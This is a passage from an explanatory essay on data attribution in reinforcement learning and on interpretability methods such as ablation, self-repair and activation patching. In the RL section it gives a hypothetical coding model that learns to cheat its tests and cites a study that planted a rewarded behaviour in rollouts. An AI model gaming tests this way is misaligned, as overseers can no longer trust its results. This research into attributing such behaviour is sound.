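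A simpler reading of this result is that averaging ten noisy scores makes them less noisy. That fits the researchers' view that the part of the score specific to one seed is unreliable. But the experiment gives little evidence about the fixed-run effect in *MAGIC*'s sense. Deleting 5,000 images changes which images share a batch, so the retrained models had the same seed as the originals but didn't follow the same run.

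Influence functions can also miss changes in the distribution of trained models. They estimate small shifts of each model within the minimum it reached, so they cannot show that removing a document would make more runs reach a different minimum. Suppose 50 of 100 models refuse a dangerous request when the document is in the training data, and 60 would refuse without it because ten runs would reach a different minimum. The average effect of removing the document on the refusal rate is +0.1, but influence functions applied to the 100 existing models might give an estimate of zero.

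Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tested whether the choice of Δ matters. For each of 20 random tenths of the training data, they removed that tenth and retrained with 50 seeds. They then ranked the 20 removals by their effect. Rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance shared about half of their top 10%. Rankings by mean and by variance shared 8% on the concrete data and 11% on handwritten digits, where chance would give 10%. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since a variance estimated from 50 runs is typically off by about 20%.

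Predicting changes in variance was also difficult. Influence functions found individual digits whose removal made the results more consistent across seeds, and retraining confirmed this. But in the comparison of whole subsets, only exact unrolled differentiation captured the changes in variance, and it requires the most compute of the methods tested.

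## What if the model produces its own later training data?

The methods so far assume that removing one example leaves the other training data unchanged. This is false in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. Developers use it to train language models after pretraining. The model writes responses to prompts, called rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and the updated model writes the next batch. Each rollout affects the final model directly, by changing its parameters, and indirectly, because the changed model writes different rollouts afterwards.

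Suppose a model learning to write code happens to produce a solution that cheats the tests, and gets a high reward. It cheats slightly more often in the next batch, and by the end of training it has produced thousands of cheating solutions. An investigator wants to know whether the first one mattered, so she removes it and trains the model again. If she uses the later rollouts exactly as they were, which is called replay, the model still gets thousands of rewards for cheating and probably learns to cheat anyway. If she instead lets the model write new rollouts, which is called recollection, it may never find the trick.

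### Two definitions

Amit Rege defines both in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*. Suppose the researcher changes the weight of the observation from round t from 1 to 1 + ε, so that ε = −1 means the model learns nothing from it. Let h be the record up to and including round t, and let c be a continuation, meaning the data from all later rounds. F_ε(c) is the behaviour of the final model after training on h and then c with the changed weight, and F₀(c) is the same with the normal weight. The replay effect is

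F_ε(c) − F₀(c)

for the continuation that the model actually collected. The conditional interventional effect is

Σ Q_ε(c) F_ε(c) − Σ Q₀(c) F₀(c)

where the sums run over all possible continuations. Q_ε(c) is the probability that the changed model would collect c after h, and Q₀(c) is the same probability for the unchanged model. For very small changes, Rege calls the rate at which this effect grows with ε the conditional interventional influence.

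The word "conditional" refers to holding h, the record through round t, fixed. This keeps the observation the researcher is asking about and lets later rounds change. She can fix this record because changing how much the model learns from an observation can't alter earlier rounds or whether the model collected that observation. If she also fixed everything after round t, only one continuation would be possible and the effect would reduce to replay. If she fixed only the rounds before t, the observation itself could vary, and she would get an average over whatever the model might have collected in that round.

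The result is specific to one run up to round t and is an average over possible runs after that round. If later data don't depend on the model, as in trajectory-specific attribution on fixed data, the result is the average replay effect.

### A bandit with two answers

Replay and recollection can differ on whether an observation helped or hurt. Rege proves this with a two-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, or arms. The learner picks arm 1 with probability p. If the arm it picks pays nothing, p stays the same. If it picks arm 1 and arm 1 pays, logit(p) rises by η/p. If it picks arm 0 and arm 0 pays, logit(p) falls by η/(1 − p), where η is the learning rate and logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

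The learner starts at p = ¼. In round one it picks arm 1 and gets a reward, which moves p to exactly ½ when η = (log 3)/4. In round two arm 1 always gives a reward and arm 0 nearly always does. The proof works for any round-two learning rate above 1, as long as arm 0's chance of giving a reward is close enough to 1. This example uses a learning rate of 2 and a chance of 99%, and defines the behaviour as the final value of p. If the learner had learned nothing from round one, it would have entered round two at p = ¼.

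| Round two | Chance with the first update | Chance without it | Final p with it | Final p without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 50% | 25% | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Arm 0 pays | 49.5% | 74.25% | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Arm 0 does not pay | 0.5% | 0.75% | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The average final p is 0.502 with the first update. Replay keeps the original chances and changes only the final values, which gives 0.512, so removing the update appears to raise p by 0.010. Recollection also changes the chances, which gives 0.268, a fall of 0.234. Because arm 1 is the better arm, the first reward appears slightly harmful under replay, but recollection shows that it helped a great deal.

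Replay gives a positive number because of the division by p. A learner that enters round two at ¼ makes a larger update when arm 1 gives a reward, and ends up slightly higher than one that enters at ½. But it is also half as likely to pick arm 1, which replay doesn't account for.

Rege explains the reversal differently, as a learner correcting itself after it gets a zero reward. That explanation does not fit the proof, because a zero reward changes nothing under this update rule.

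The example also depends on a very large step, which takes p from 0.5 to 0.98 in one round. Rege proves that the gap between the two influences shrinks with the square of the learning rate if p stays away from 0 and 1. With a second learning rate of 0.1 instead of 2, the two influences have the same sign, and the replay influence is 90% of the interventional one. But this result covers only two rounds, and small discrepancies may add up over the hundreds of rounds in a real training run.

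### What replay leaves out

The interventional effect splits into two parts:

Σ Q₀(c) [F_ε(c) − F₀(c)] + Σ [Q_ε(c) − Q₀(c)] F_ε(c)

The first sum is the expected replay effect, which is +0.010 in the bandit. The second comes from the shift in future data and is −0.244. Rege's theorem gives the same split for very small changes in weight.

More detailed replays can't recover the second sum in general. Rege constructs a family of environments that a researcher could not tell apart even if she knew how likely every continuation was under the original training and how the final model would change along each one for every possible weight. The model has one parameter, θ, which is 0 after normal training on the first observation and −1 if the model learns nothing from it. The second observation is then 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γθ)), where γ is a property of the environment, and the final result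 is that second observation.

At θ = 0, the probability of a 1 is 50% whatever γ is. Replay never shows an effect, because it fixes the second observation. But removing the first observation's influence lowers that probability to 2% if γ is 4 and raises it to 98% if γ is −4. The researcher has no information about how the environment responds to a different model.

Logged data are enough in a contextual bandit, where the learner sees a context, chooses an action and gets a reward, if the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions. Contexts and rewards may depend on the past record but not directly on the model. If the researcher knows the update rule, the probability of each action and how to score the final model, she can reweight each continuation by

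(probability of its actions under the changed model) / (probability under the original model)

In the example, continuations with arm 1 get a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and those with arm 0 get 1.5. Using these weights to average the "without" values in the table gives 0.268, the right answer. The method also requires overlap, meaning that the original model could have produced anything the changed model might produce.

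Training a language model on a fixed list of prompts with an automatic checker seems to fit this case, since developers can compute the probability of every response, but the weights can become very large because the ratios multiply. If each of 1,000 later responses were 1% more likely under the changed model, the weight would be about 21,000, so a few continuations would dominate the average. The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows the whole distribution of continuations, but one training run supplies only one continuation. If users ask different questions in response to the model's behaviour, in ways that nobody has modelled, the reweighting is no longer valid.

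### What current methods estimate

Rege classifies attribution methods by three choices: the unit whose weight changes, what happens to later data, and the target, meaning the quantity measured at the end.

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of later data by measuring influence within a single round of training. They work with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that collects a batch of data, takes several small training steps on it, then discards it. They can score each record with TracIn because the data are fixed within a round. They leave out the effect on later batches because sampling is random and can't be differentiated directly, and they warn that the resulting errors may compound exponentially over rounds.

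*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method, I-PPO, scores each response by its gradient similarity to a set of solutions that people preferred, and drops responses with negative scores. I-PPO beat ordinary PPO in nearly all the paper's tests, which is good evidence that the filter is useful. However, the score still describes only a single training step.

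Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow the effect through later rounds. They track Δ, the accumulated change in the parameters, and update it at each step by

Δ ← (I − ηH)Δ + BΔ₀

The first term is the same as in unrolled differentiation. In the second, Δ₀ is the value of Δ when the model collected the current batch, and B describes how a small change in the model would alter that batch. B uses the fact that an action's probability changes smoothly with the parameters, even though a single random action can't be differentiated. Without B, the method estimates replay.

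The table also includes RFT-Inf and CROPI, two methods for language models, as Rege classifies them.

| Method | Unit | Later data | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | One recorded action | None after the current round | An action's probability or a stand-in for reward, after the round |
| I-PPO | One response | None after the current step | Loss on preferred solutions |
| RL-IF without B | One use of a record | Replayed | Stand-in for reward several rounds later |
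| RL-IF with B | One use of a record | Recollected, approximately | Stand-in for reward several rounds later |
| RFT-Inf | A training sample, over all its uses | Retraces the original optimisation path | Final training reward |
| CROPI | A prompt, response or training sample | Old rollouts stand in for new ones | Training objective |

A short-term score can be a poor guide to the final model. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Liu and colleagues found that some records that looked harmful over one round were beneficial over several.

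It is hard to identify which rollouts caused a behaviour, even when the cause was planted. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter language model extra reward for answering a made-up word with a particular nonsense word. In three runs of a closely matched setup, retraining without the rewarded rollouts cut the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect. Gradient-based methods seemed to find the responsible rollouts at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking rollouts by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour, did about as well. Scores for individual rollouts were also unstable, and on one trained model a fresh set of responses was enough to reverse the conclusion.

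### Has anyone compared replay with recollection?

In the closest experiment, Liu and colleagues tested RL-IF with and without B against retraining in which the model collected new data. For two simulated walking robots, they removed 100 random subsets of the records and retrained 32 times for each subset. The linear datamodeling scores were 0.192 with B and 0.191 without it for one robot, and 0.218 with or without it for the other. On FrozenLake, a small grid game, they removed single records, and the correlation with the true effect was 0.687 with B and 0.461 without it. The standard errors were 0.04 and 0.16, so that difference could be due to chance.

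Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect on future data is often small. Their evidence is limited because their comparisons covered only two rounds of training, so later data had little opportunity to diverge. In practice, their B accounts only for changes in which action the model picks in a given situation. It leaves out changes in which situations the model gets into, which could matter a lot for a walking robot. They also did not directly compare replayed retraining with recollected retraining.

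They also used RL-IF, but only the version without B, to make a language model with 2.7 billion parameters less toxic. That version suits the application because their procedure is itself a replay. It filters out harmful rollouts and then trains again on the recorded ones that remain.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment at language-model scale appears to have made the same change to training twice, once with replay and once with recollection, so the size of the gap for these models is unknown.

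Replay may also be difficult at that scale. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) replayed the training record of a model with 1.7 billion parameters without removing anything. In principle, this should reproduce the original run exactly, but the share of maths problems the replayed model solved rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. A standard correction delayed the collapse until about step 600.

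The proposed explanation is that the algorithm subtracts an average reward, which has no net effect while a model trains on its own responses. Once tiny numerical differences separate the replayed model from the original, the subtraction pushes them further apart. An investigator who removed one rollout and replayed the rest could mistake this drift for the rollout's effect, so she would need at least a control replay with nothing removed.

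Training the model to imitate the recorded rollouts, both right and wrong, was stable and closely tracked the original run. But this method makes early rollouts look unimportant. On three benchmarks, imitating only the last of 1,000 batches brought the base model within one percentage point of the original run's final performance. If the last batch is enough, deleting a rollout from the first batch would change almost nothing, even if the model would never have produced the last batch without that rollout.

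## What does removing a component from a model measure?

Researchers can also study a finished model by interfering with its parts while it runs. The most common method is ablation, in which they replace a component's output with an uninformative value and see what changes. If the model can no longer do arithmetic afterwards, the component was presumably involved in arithmetic.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Later layers take this total as input, and the model uses it to make its prediction. The numbers that components compute are called activations and, unlike parameters,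 they depend on the input.

Later layers need some number where the component's output used to be, so "without this component" has no meaning until somebody chooses a replacement. There are four common choices:

| Method | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | What if the component always output zero? |
| Mean ablation | Its average output over a reference set of inputs | What if it always output that average? |
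| Resample ablation | Its output on another input, picked at random | What if it responded to an unrelated input? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to normal | How well could the model do if the component's output never varied? |

Suppose a component's output, a, is 1 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half, and the model outputs (a − 2)². With the component in place, the model outputs 1 on every input.

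| Method | Value of a | Model's output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | +3 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Resample | 1 or 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Best constant | 1 or 3 | 1 | 0 |

This model gives the same output whether a is 1 or 3. Zero and mean ablation still change the output, because they replace a with 0 and 2 respectively. These values are off-distribution, meaning that the component never produces them in normal use.

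Resampling always uses a value the component produces, but it can create combinations of values that never occur. Suppose a is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the output is (a − b)², where b comes from another component and always equals a. The output is normally 0. Resampling a pairs a 1 with a 3 half the time, which raises the average output to 2. Mean ablation raises it to 1, the lowest average possible when replacing a with a constant, and zero ablation raises it to 5.

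The result of mean ablation also depends on the reference set used to compute the mean. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every arithmetic question and 0 on other text. If the reference set contains only arithmetic questions, the mean is 5 and ablation changes nothing on those questions. If it contains ordinary text, the mean is close to 0 and ablation removes the signal. Both results are valid, but they answer different questions, and a researcher who reports only "mean ablation" hasn't specified which one she asked.

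### The best constant

Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that people who ablate a component usually want to know how well the model could have done without it. They distinguish two ways that replacing the component's output can make the model perform worse. The replacement deletes information about the current input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing.

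Replacing a component's output with any constant deletes all the information it carries, so they attribute any difference in damage between constants to spoofing. They also prove that zero, mean and resample ablation can never do less damage than the best constant. Resampling averages the damage from many constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest value.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is John. They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. If they are right about spoofing, most of the damage from the older methods had little to do with losing what the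 component computed.

The best constant isn't the right choice for every question, though. Deleting a head to save computing time has the same effect as replacing its output with zero, so zero ablation measures what an engineer planning to do that needs to know, even if the zero is off-distribution. The best constant can also hide a component that matters. If a head outputs the same value on every prompt in a task, the best constant can reproduce that value, and the head scores zero even if the model would fail without that value.

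### How faithful is a circuit?

Researchers often test a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task, by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. They call this measure faithfulness. For the best-known circuit, which completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, the original researchers reported a faithfulness of 87%. With only the circuit working, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names was 87% of the full model's gap.

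Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method. The score fell when they replaced mean ablation with resampling, and it rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components. When they ablated connections at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. They find this worrying because that version best matches what the original researchers claimed about the circuit. The score also rose steadily as they used more prompts to calculate the mean.

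The score even depended on whether the gaps were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's gap by the full model's. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 2 and 0.4. Averaging first gives 1.2/2.05, or 59%. Dividing first gives 50% and 400%, which average to 225%. On the real circuit, dividing first also gave substantially higher scores, and some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

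The denominator differs between papers as well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the score that remains when everything is ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1, this gives 67%, while the simpler ratio gives 75%.

Different kinds of ablation can define different correct circuits in the same model. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that were compiled from a known program instead of trained. One of them computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's, and it has a connection that carries only each character's position. Resampling leaves this information intact because position doesn't depend on the text, so the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, which makes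 the connection essential. All three circuit-finding algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly when it was defined by the same kind of ablation the algorithms used. Much of the algorithms' earlier apparent failure came from comparing their results with a circuit defined by a different kind of ablation.

Later work has found the same sensitivity in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested its circuits by replacing the activations on excluded connections with those from an altered prompt. With mean ablation instead, its circuits for one programming task scored 0.00 on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but still scored 0.92 on Llama-3.2-1B.

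In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying text from five small language models. Many researchers keep all of a component's outgoing connections if any one of them is in the circuit. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The circuits also differed depending on whether the text used common or rare tokens, but they worked about equally well on both. Several different circuits may therefore pass the same test.

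### Is the circuit specific to its task?

A large drop in accuracy after ablating a circuit shows that the model's performance on the task depends on it, but everything else the model does may depend on the same components. Li and Subramani (2026) checked this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used a fast scoring method to pick the top 10% of components. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these selections. They set the circuit to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating a random set of the same size and mix of component types.

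Ablating most circuits did more damage than ablating their random controls. But ablating another task's circuit was usually about as harmful as ablating the task's own. With the EAP-IG scoring method, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating other tasks' circuits. With the RelP scoring method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, which plausibly perform general computations that every task requires.

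Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual neurons, the small units inside MLP blocks. Removing a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's circuit, so these circuits were much more specific than those made of whole components, but they were hardly consistent from one prompt to the next. The task's circuit covered about 4% of the neurons picked for a typical prompt, compared with 78% to 89% for whole components. The main conclusions held when they used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

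The circuit depended more on the scoring method than on the task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56% of their combined components, whereas the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23%.

### A placebo for ablation

Any large enough disturbance in a sensitive part of a network will damage the network, whatever information it removes. A drug trial uses a placebo to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of taking a pill. Kousar and Zia (2026) devised a similar control for ablation in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*.

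MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan the parts of an image in sequence. Kousar and Zia ablated each block by replacing its output with its mean. For the control, they shuffled the resulting change in the block's output among its channels. For example, if the ablation changes three channels by 2, −1 and 0, the control might change them by 0, 2 and −1. The shuffled change has the same size and is made at the same place, but no longer matches what the block computed.

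On all 50,000 test images, ablating a single block of the smallest model lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled controls lowered it by almost the same amount. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the difference was 0.016 points, with a 90% interval from 0.044 points more damage from the control to 0.016 points more from the ablation. Ablating the block with the largest effect lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, while its control lowered it by 1.29. That block appears to sit where the network is most fragile, though a standard analysis would have identified it as the most important block in the model.

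The test can detect differences. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, ablating some layers reduced performance by up to 4.2 points more than the control did. MambaVision's differences were small partly because ablating its blocks did little damage. Relative to that damage, they were similar to those in Swin-T, another attention-only model.

Ablating all six attention blocks at once lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. A control that kept the disturbances aligned with one another lowered it by 7.8 points. So the blocks computed something important together that ablating them one at a time barely showed.

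The choice of reference set could hide the difference between ablation and the control. When Kousar and Zia ran the model on larger images and recalculated the means for those images, ablation did 0.23 points more damage than the control. The difference disappeared when they reused the means from the smaller images.

### When other components make up the loss

A component can also seem unimportant because other components compensate when it is removed, an effect researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this by ablating one layer at a time in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player was known for.

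"The Hydra Effect" distinguishes two effects of an ablation on the logit of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is what the ablation would do if every other component's output stayed the same. The total effect includes later layers' responses to the ablation. In the middle layers, those responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before, and in other cases MLP blocks that normally lowered the answer's logit lowered it less.

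Ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. This resembles the treatment policy strategy in a drug trial, which counts a patient's recovery even if rescue medicine caused it. The direct effect is closer to the hypothetical strategy, which estimates what would happen if no rescue medicine were available. Both are legitimate estimands, but a small total effect is poor evidence that a component does little in the intact model.

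In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair when they ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the logit rose after ablation.

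Part of self-repair comes from rescaling. Before making its prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything left in it is scaled up. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. If the remaining 9.5 grows by 2%, the logit falls to 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. If it grows by 6%, the logit rises to 10.07. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair. Zero ablation can have an especially large effect on the stream's size.

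Researchers dispute whether the rest is a reaction at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already counteracting the ablated one. They studied models that judge statements true or false, and measured the dose, meaning how much of a component's true-or-false signal survives an intervention. A dose of +1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between the two values, and −1 is the opposite signal.

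If the component that outputs 1 or 3 uses 3 for true statements, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 and resampling gives +1 or −1. Zero ablation gives −2 on true statements, reversing the signal and doubling its size. On false statements it gives +2, which doubles the signal that the ablation was meant to remove.

Ahmad and colleagues found that a later component's contribution to the right answer roughly follows a straight line:

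contribution = own + γ × dose

If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component normally contributes −0.5, so it opposes the right answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes +0.5. Someone who saw only these two points might conclude that the component had begun compensating for the missing signal, although it followed the same rule throughout. The researchers tested 81 later components in four models. Of these, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses that the researchers had not used to fit them. This is good evidence against a mechanism that switches on when the signal disappears, but it comes from one task and from components chosen because their weights linked them to words about truth or falsehood.

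Other researchers describe some backups as dormant. In GPT-2 small, three heads contribute heavily to supplying the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the gap between the right and wrong names, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the backups along with the three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Removing heads one at a time misses their combined effect, as it did with the five copies of a fact in the training data.

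Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as a useless component in any measurement made on one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and look for effects that are larger the second time. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

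### A network that never had the component

Ablation does not estimate what the model would have been like if developers had trained it without the component. The remaining parameters developed alongside that component, and ablation does not retrain them to work without it. Similarly, stopping a medicine suddenly after ten years is a poor guide to how a patient would have fared if she had never taken it.

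Ablating a component and retraining the model without it can give different results even in a trivial case. In the model whose output is (a − b)², a and b are normally equal, so the output is always 0. A model trained without a could also learn to output 0, so retraining would show no loss. But zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation of a all raise the average output.

A trained network can depend on a part that its designers could have left out. Two results from image classifiers suggest this. Ablating all six Mamba blocks in the smallest MambaVision model lowered its accuracy by 3.9 points. But Kousar and Zia note that other researchers built MambaOut by removing the sequence-scanning part from Mamba blocks and training the network from scratch, and it matched the original design at classifying images. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks and the removed parts were different.

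## What does swapping in activations from another input measure?

In activation patching, researchers replace a component's output with its output on another input, as in resample ablation, except that they choose the other input on purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome":

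1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for each component of interest.

The second prompt determines what patching can reveal. Both prompts here are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching between them won't reveal components that only track the language or the kind of question. Using "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the second prompt shows where the model represents the language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" shows where it represents which fact is wanted.

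### Noising and denoising

Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour the clean prompt, and the other one the corrupted prompt. They can patch in either direction. In noising, they run the model on the clean prompt, replace one component's output with its output from the corrupted prompt, and measure how much of the behaviour is lost. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt, replace one component's output with its output from the clean prompt, and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

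These two methods can give opposite results, so they don't measure the same thing. Suppose two components feed a gate, and each sends it a 1 on the clean prompt and a 0 on the corrupted one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is.

| Gate | Both clean | One clean, one corrupted | Both corrupted | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
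| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The noising effect is the drop from "both clean" to the mixed case, and the denoising effect is the rise from "both corrupted" to the mixed case. Someone who used only noising would conclude that the components behind the OR gate do nothing, and someone who used only denoising would conclude the same about those behind the AND gate.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. However, a late component can pass the denoising test and still depend on earlier components, because they helped produce the clean output being restored. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented example, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean output restores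 the correct prediction, even though the neuron could not have produced that output without the head.

### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out exactly how the two directions differ. They use causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes. Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted input and M the component. Y(a) is the model's output on the clean input, and Y(a, M(a′)) is its output on the clean input when M has its corrupted value. Noising estimates the natural indirect effect:

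NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Denoising estimates the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The interaction effect combines all four outputs:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

Adding PIE to INT cancels Y(a′, M(a)) and Y(a′), which leaves Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)). Therefore

NIE = PIE + INT

For the AND gate this is 1 = 0 + 1, and for the OR gate it is 0 = 1 − 1. INT is the part of a component's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is positive if the component matters more when everything else is clean, and negative if it matters less.

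In medicine, nobody can observe the mixed outcomes directly. If a drug improves health partly by improving sleep, measuring the natural indirect effect requires observing a patient who takes the drug but sleeps exactly as she would have on placebo. With a language model, researchers can observe the equivalent case by running the model on one input with activations swapped in from another.

Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, defined it as the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. They follow a later convention, so a "natural indirect effect" reported in a paper could be either quantity.

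Transformers almost guarantee some interaction, because each component adds its output to the residual stream and later layers process the total. Suppose the output is (m + b)², where m comes from the component and b from everything else. The corrupted prompt gives m = 0 and b = 0, and the clean prompt gives m = 1 and b = 3. Noising lowers the output from 16 to 9, an effect of 7, while denoising raises it from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 6. If the output were 4(m + b), both effects would be 4 and the interaction would be zero.

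The general formula is

INT = δ_M · H̄ · δ_B

where δ_M is how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, δ_B is how far the rest of the stream moves, and H̄ is the average curvature of the output between them. In the example this is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. Interaction is therefore small when the two prompts are nearly alike, or when the later layers respond almost linearly.

### How often the two measures disagree

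Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each effect and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural. It was 0.513 for a task that asks for a year later than the one given. The lowest correlations in larger models were 0.15 for indirect-object identification (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 for the year task (GPT-2 XL).

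In the earlier example of indirect-object identification, "Mary" appears twice and the model should answer "John". The correlation for this task also depended heavily on the corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it replaced them with three unrelated names.

A low correlation between the two measures may come partly from the many heads that have little effect by either one, because the correlation counts every head equally. So a low correlation doesn't by itself show that researchers would choose the wrong components. But in the indirect-object task, the two measures also differ on the most important heads.

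### The indirect-object circuit

The known circuit for this task comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, and they traced most of this ability to 26 of its 144 attention heads. On their account, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that remains:

- Three Duplicate Token Heads detect that "Mary" has appeared before. Two Previous Token Heads and four Induction Heads work together to detect the same thing by another route.
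- Four S-Inhibition Heads use that information to turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "Mary".
- Three Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name, "John", to the output.
- Two Negative Name Mover Heads push against the name that the Name Movers copy. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes.
- Eight Backup Name Mover Heads provide the self-repair that Gong and colleagues measured.

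To find these heads, Wang and colleagues also used path patching, which changes what one component sends to particular later components and leaves its other connections alone. They discovered the backups by knocking out whole groups of heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names for the corrupted version. The effects below are changes in the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

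| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Natural effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by natural effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

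L9H9 can supply the right name almost by itself when the rest of the model has seen unrelated names. Yet corrupting it in a clean run, the more common method, known as noising, reduces performance only slightly because the rest of the model compensates for most of the loss. L9H6 even appears to be one of the most harmful heads in the model when measured by noising.

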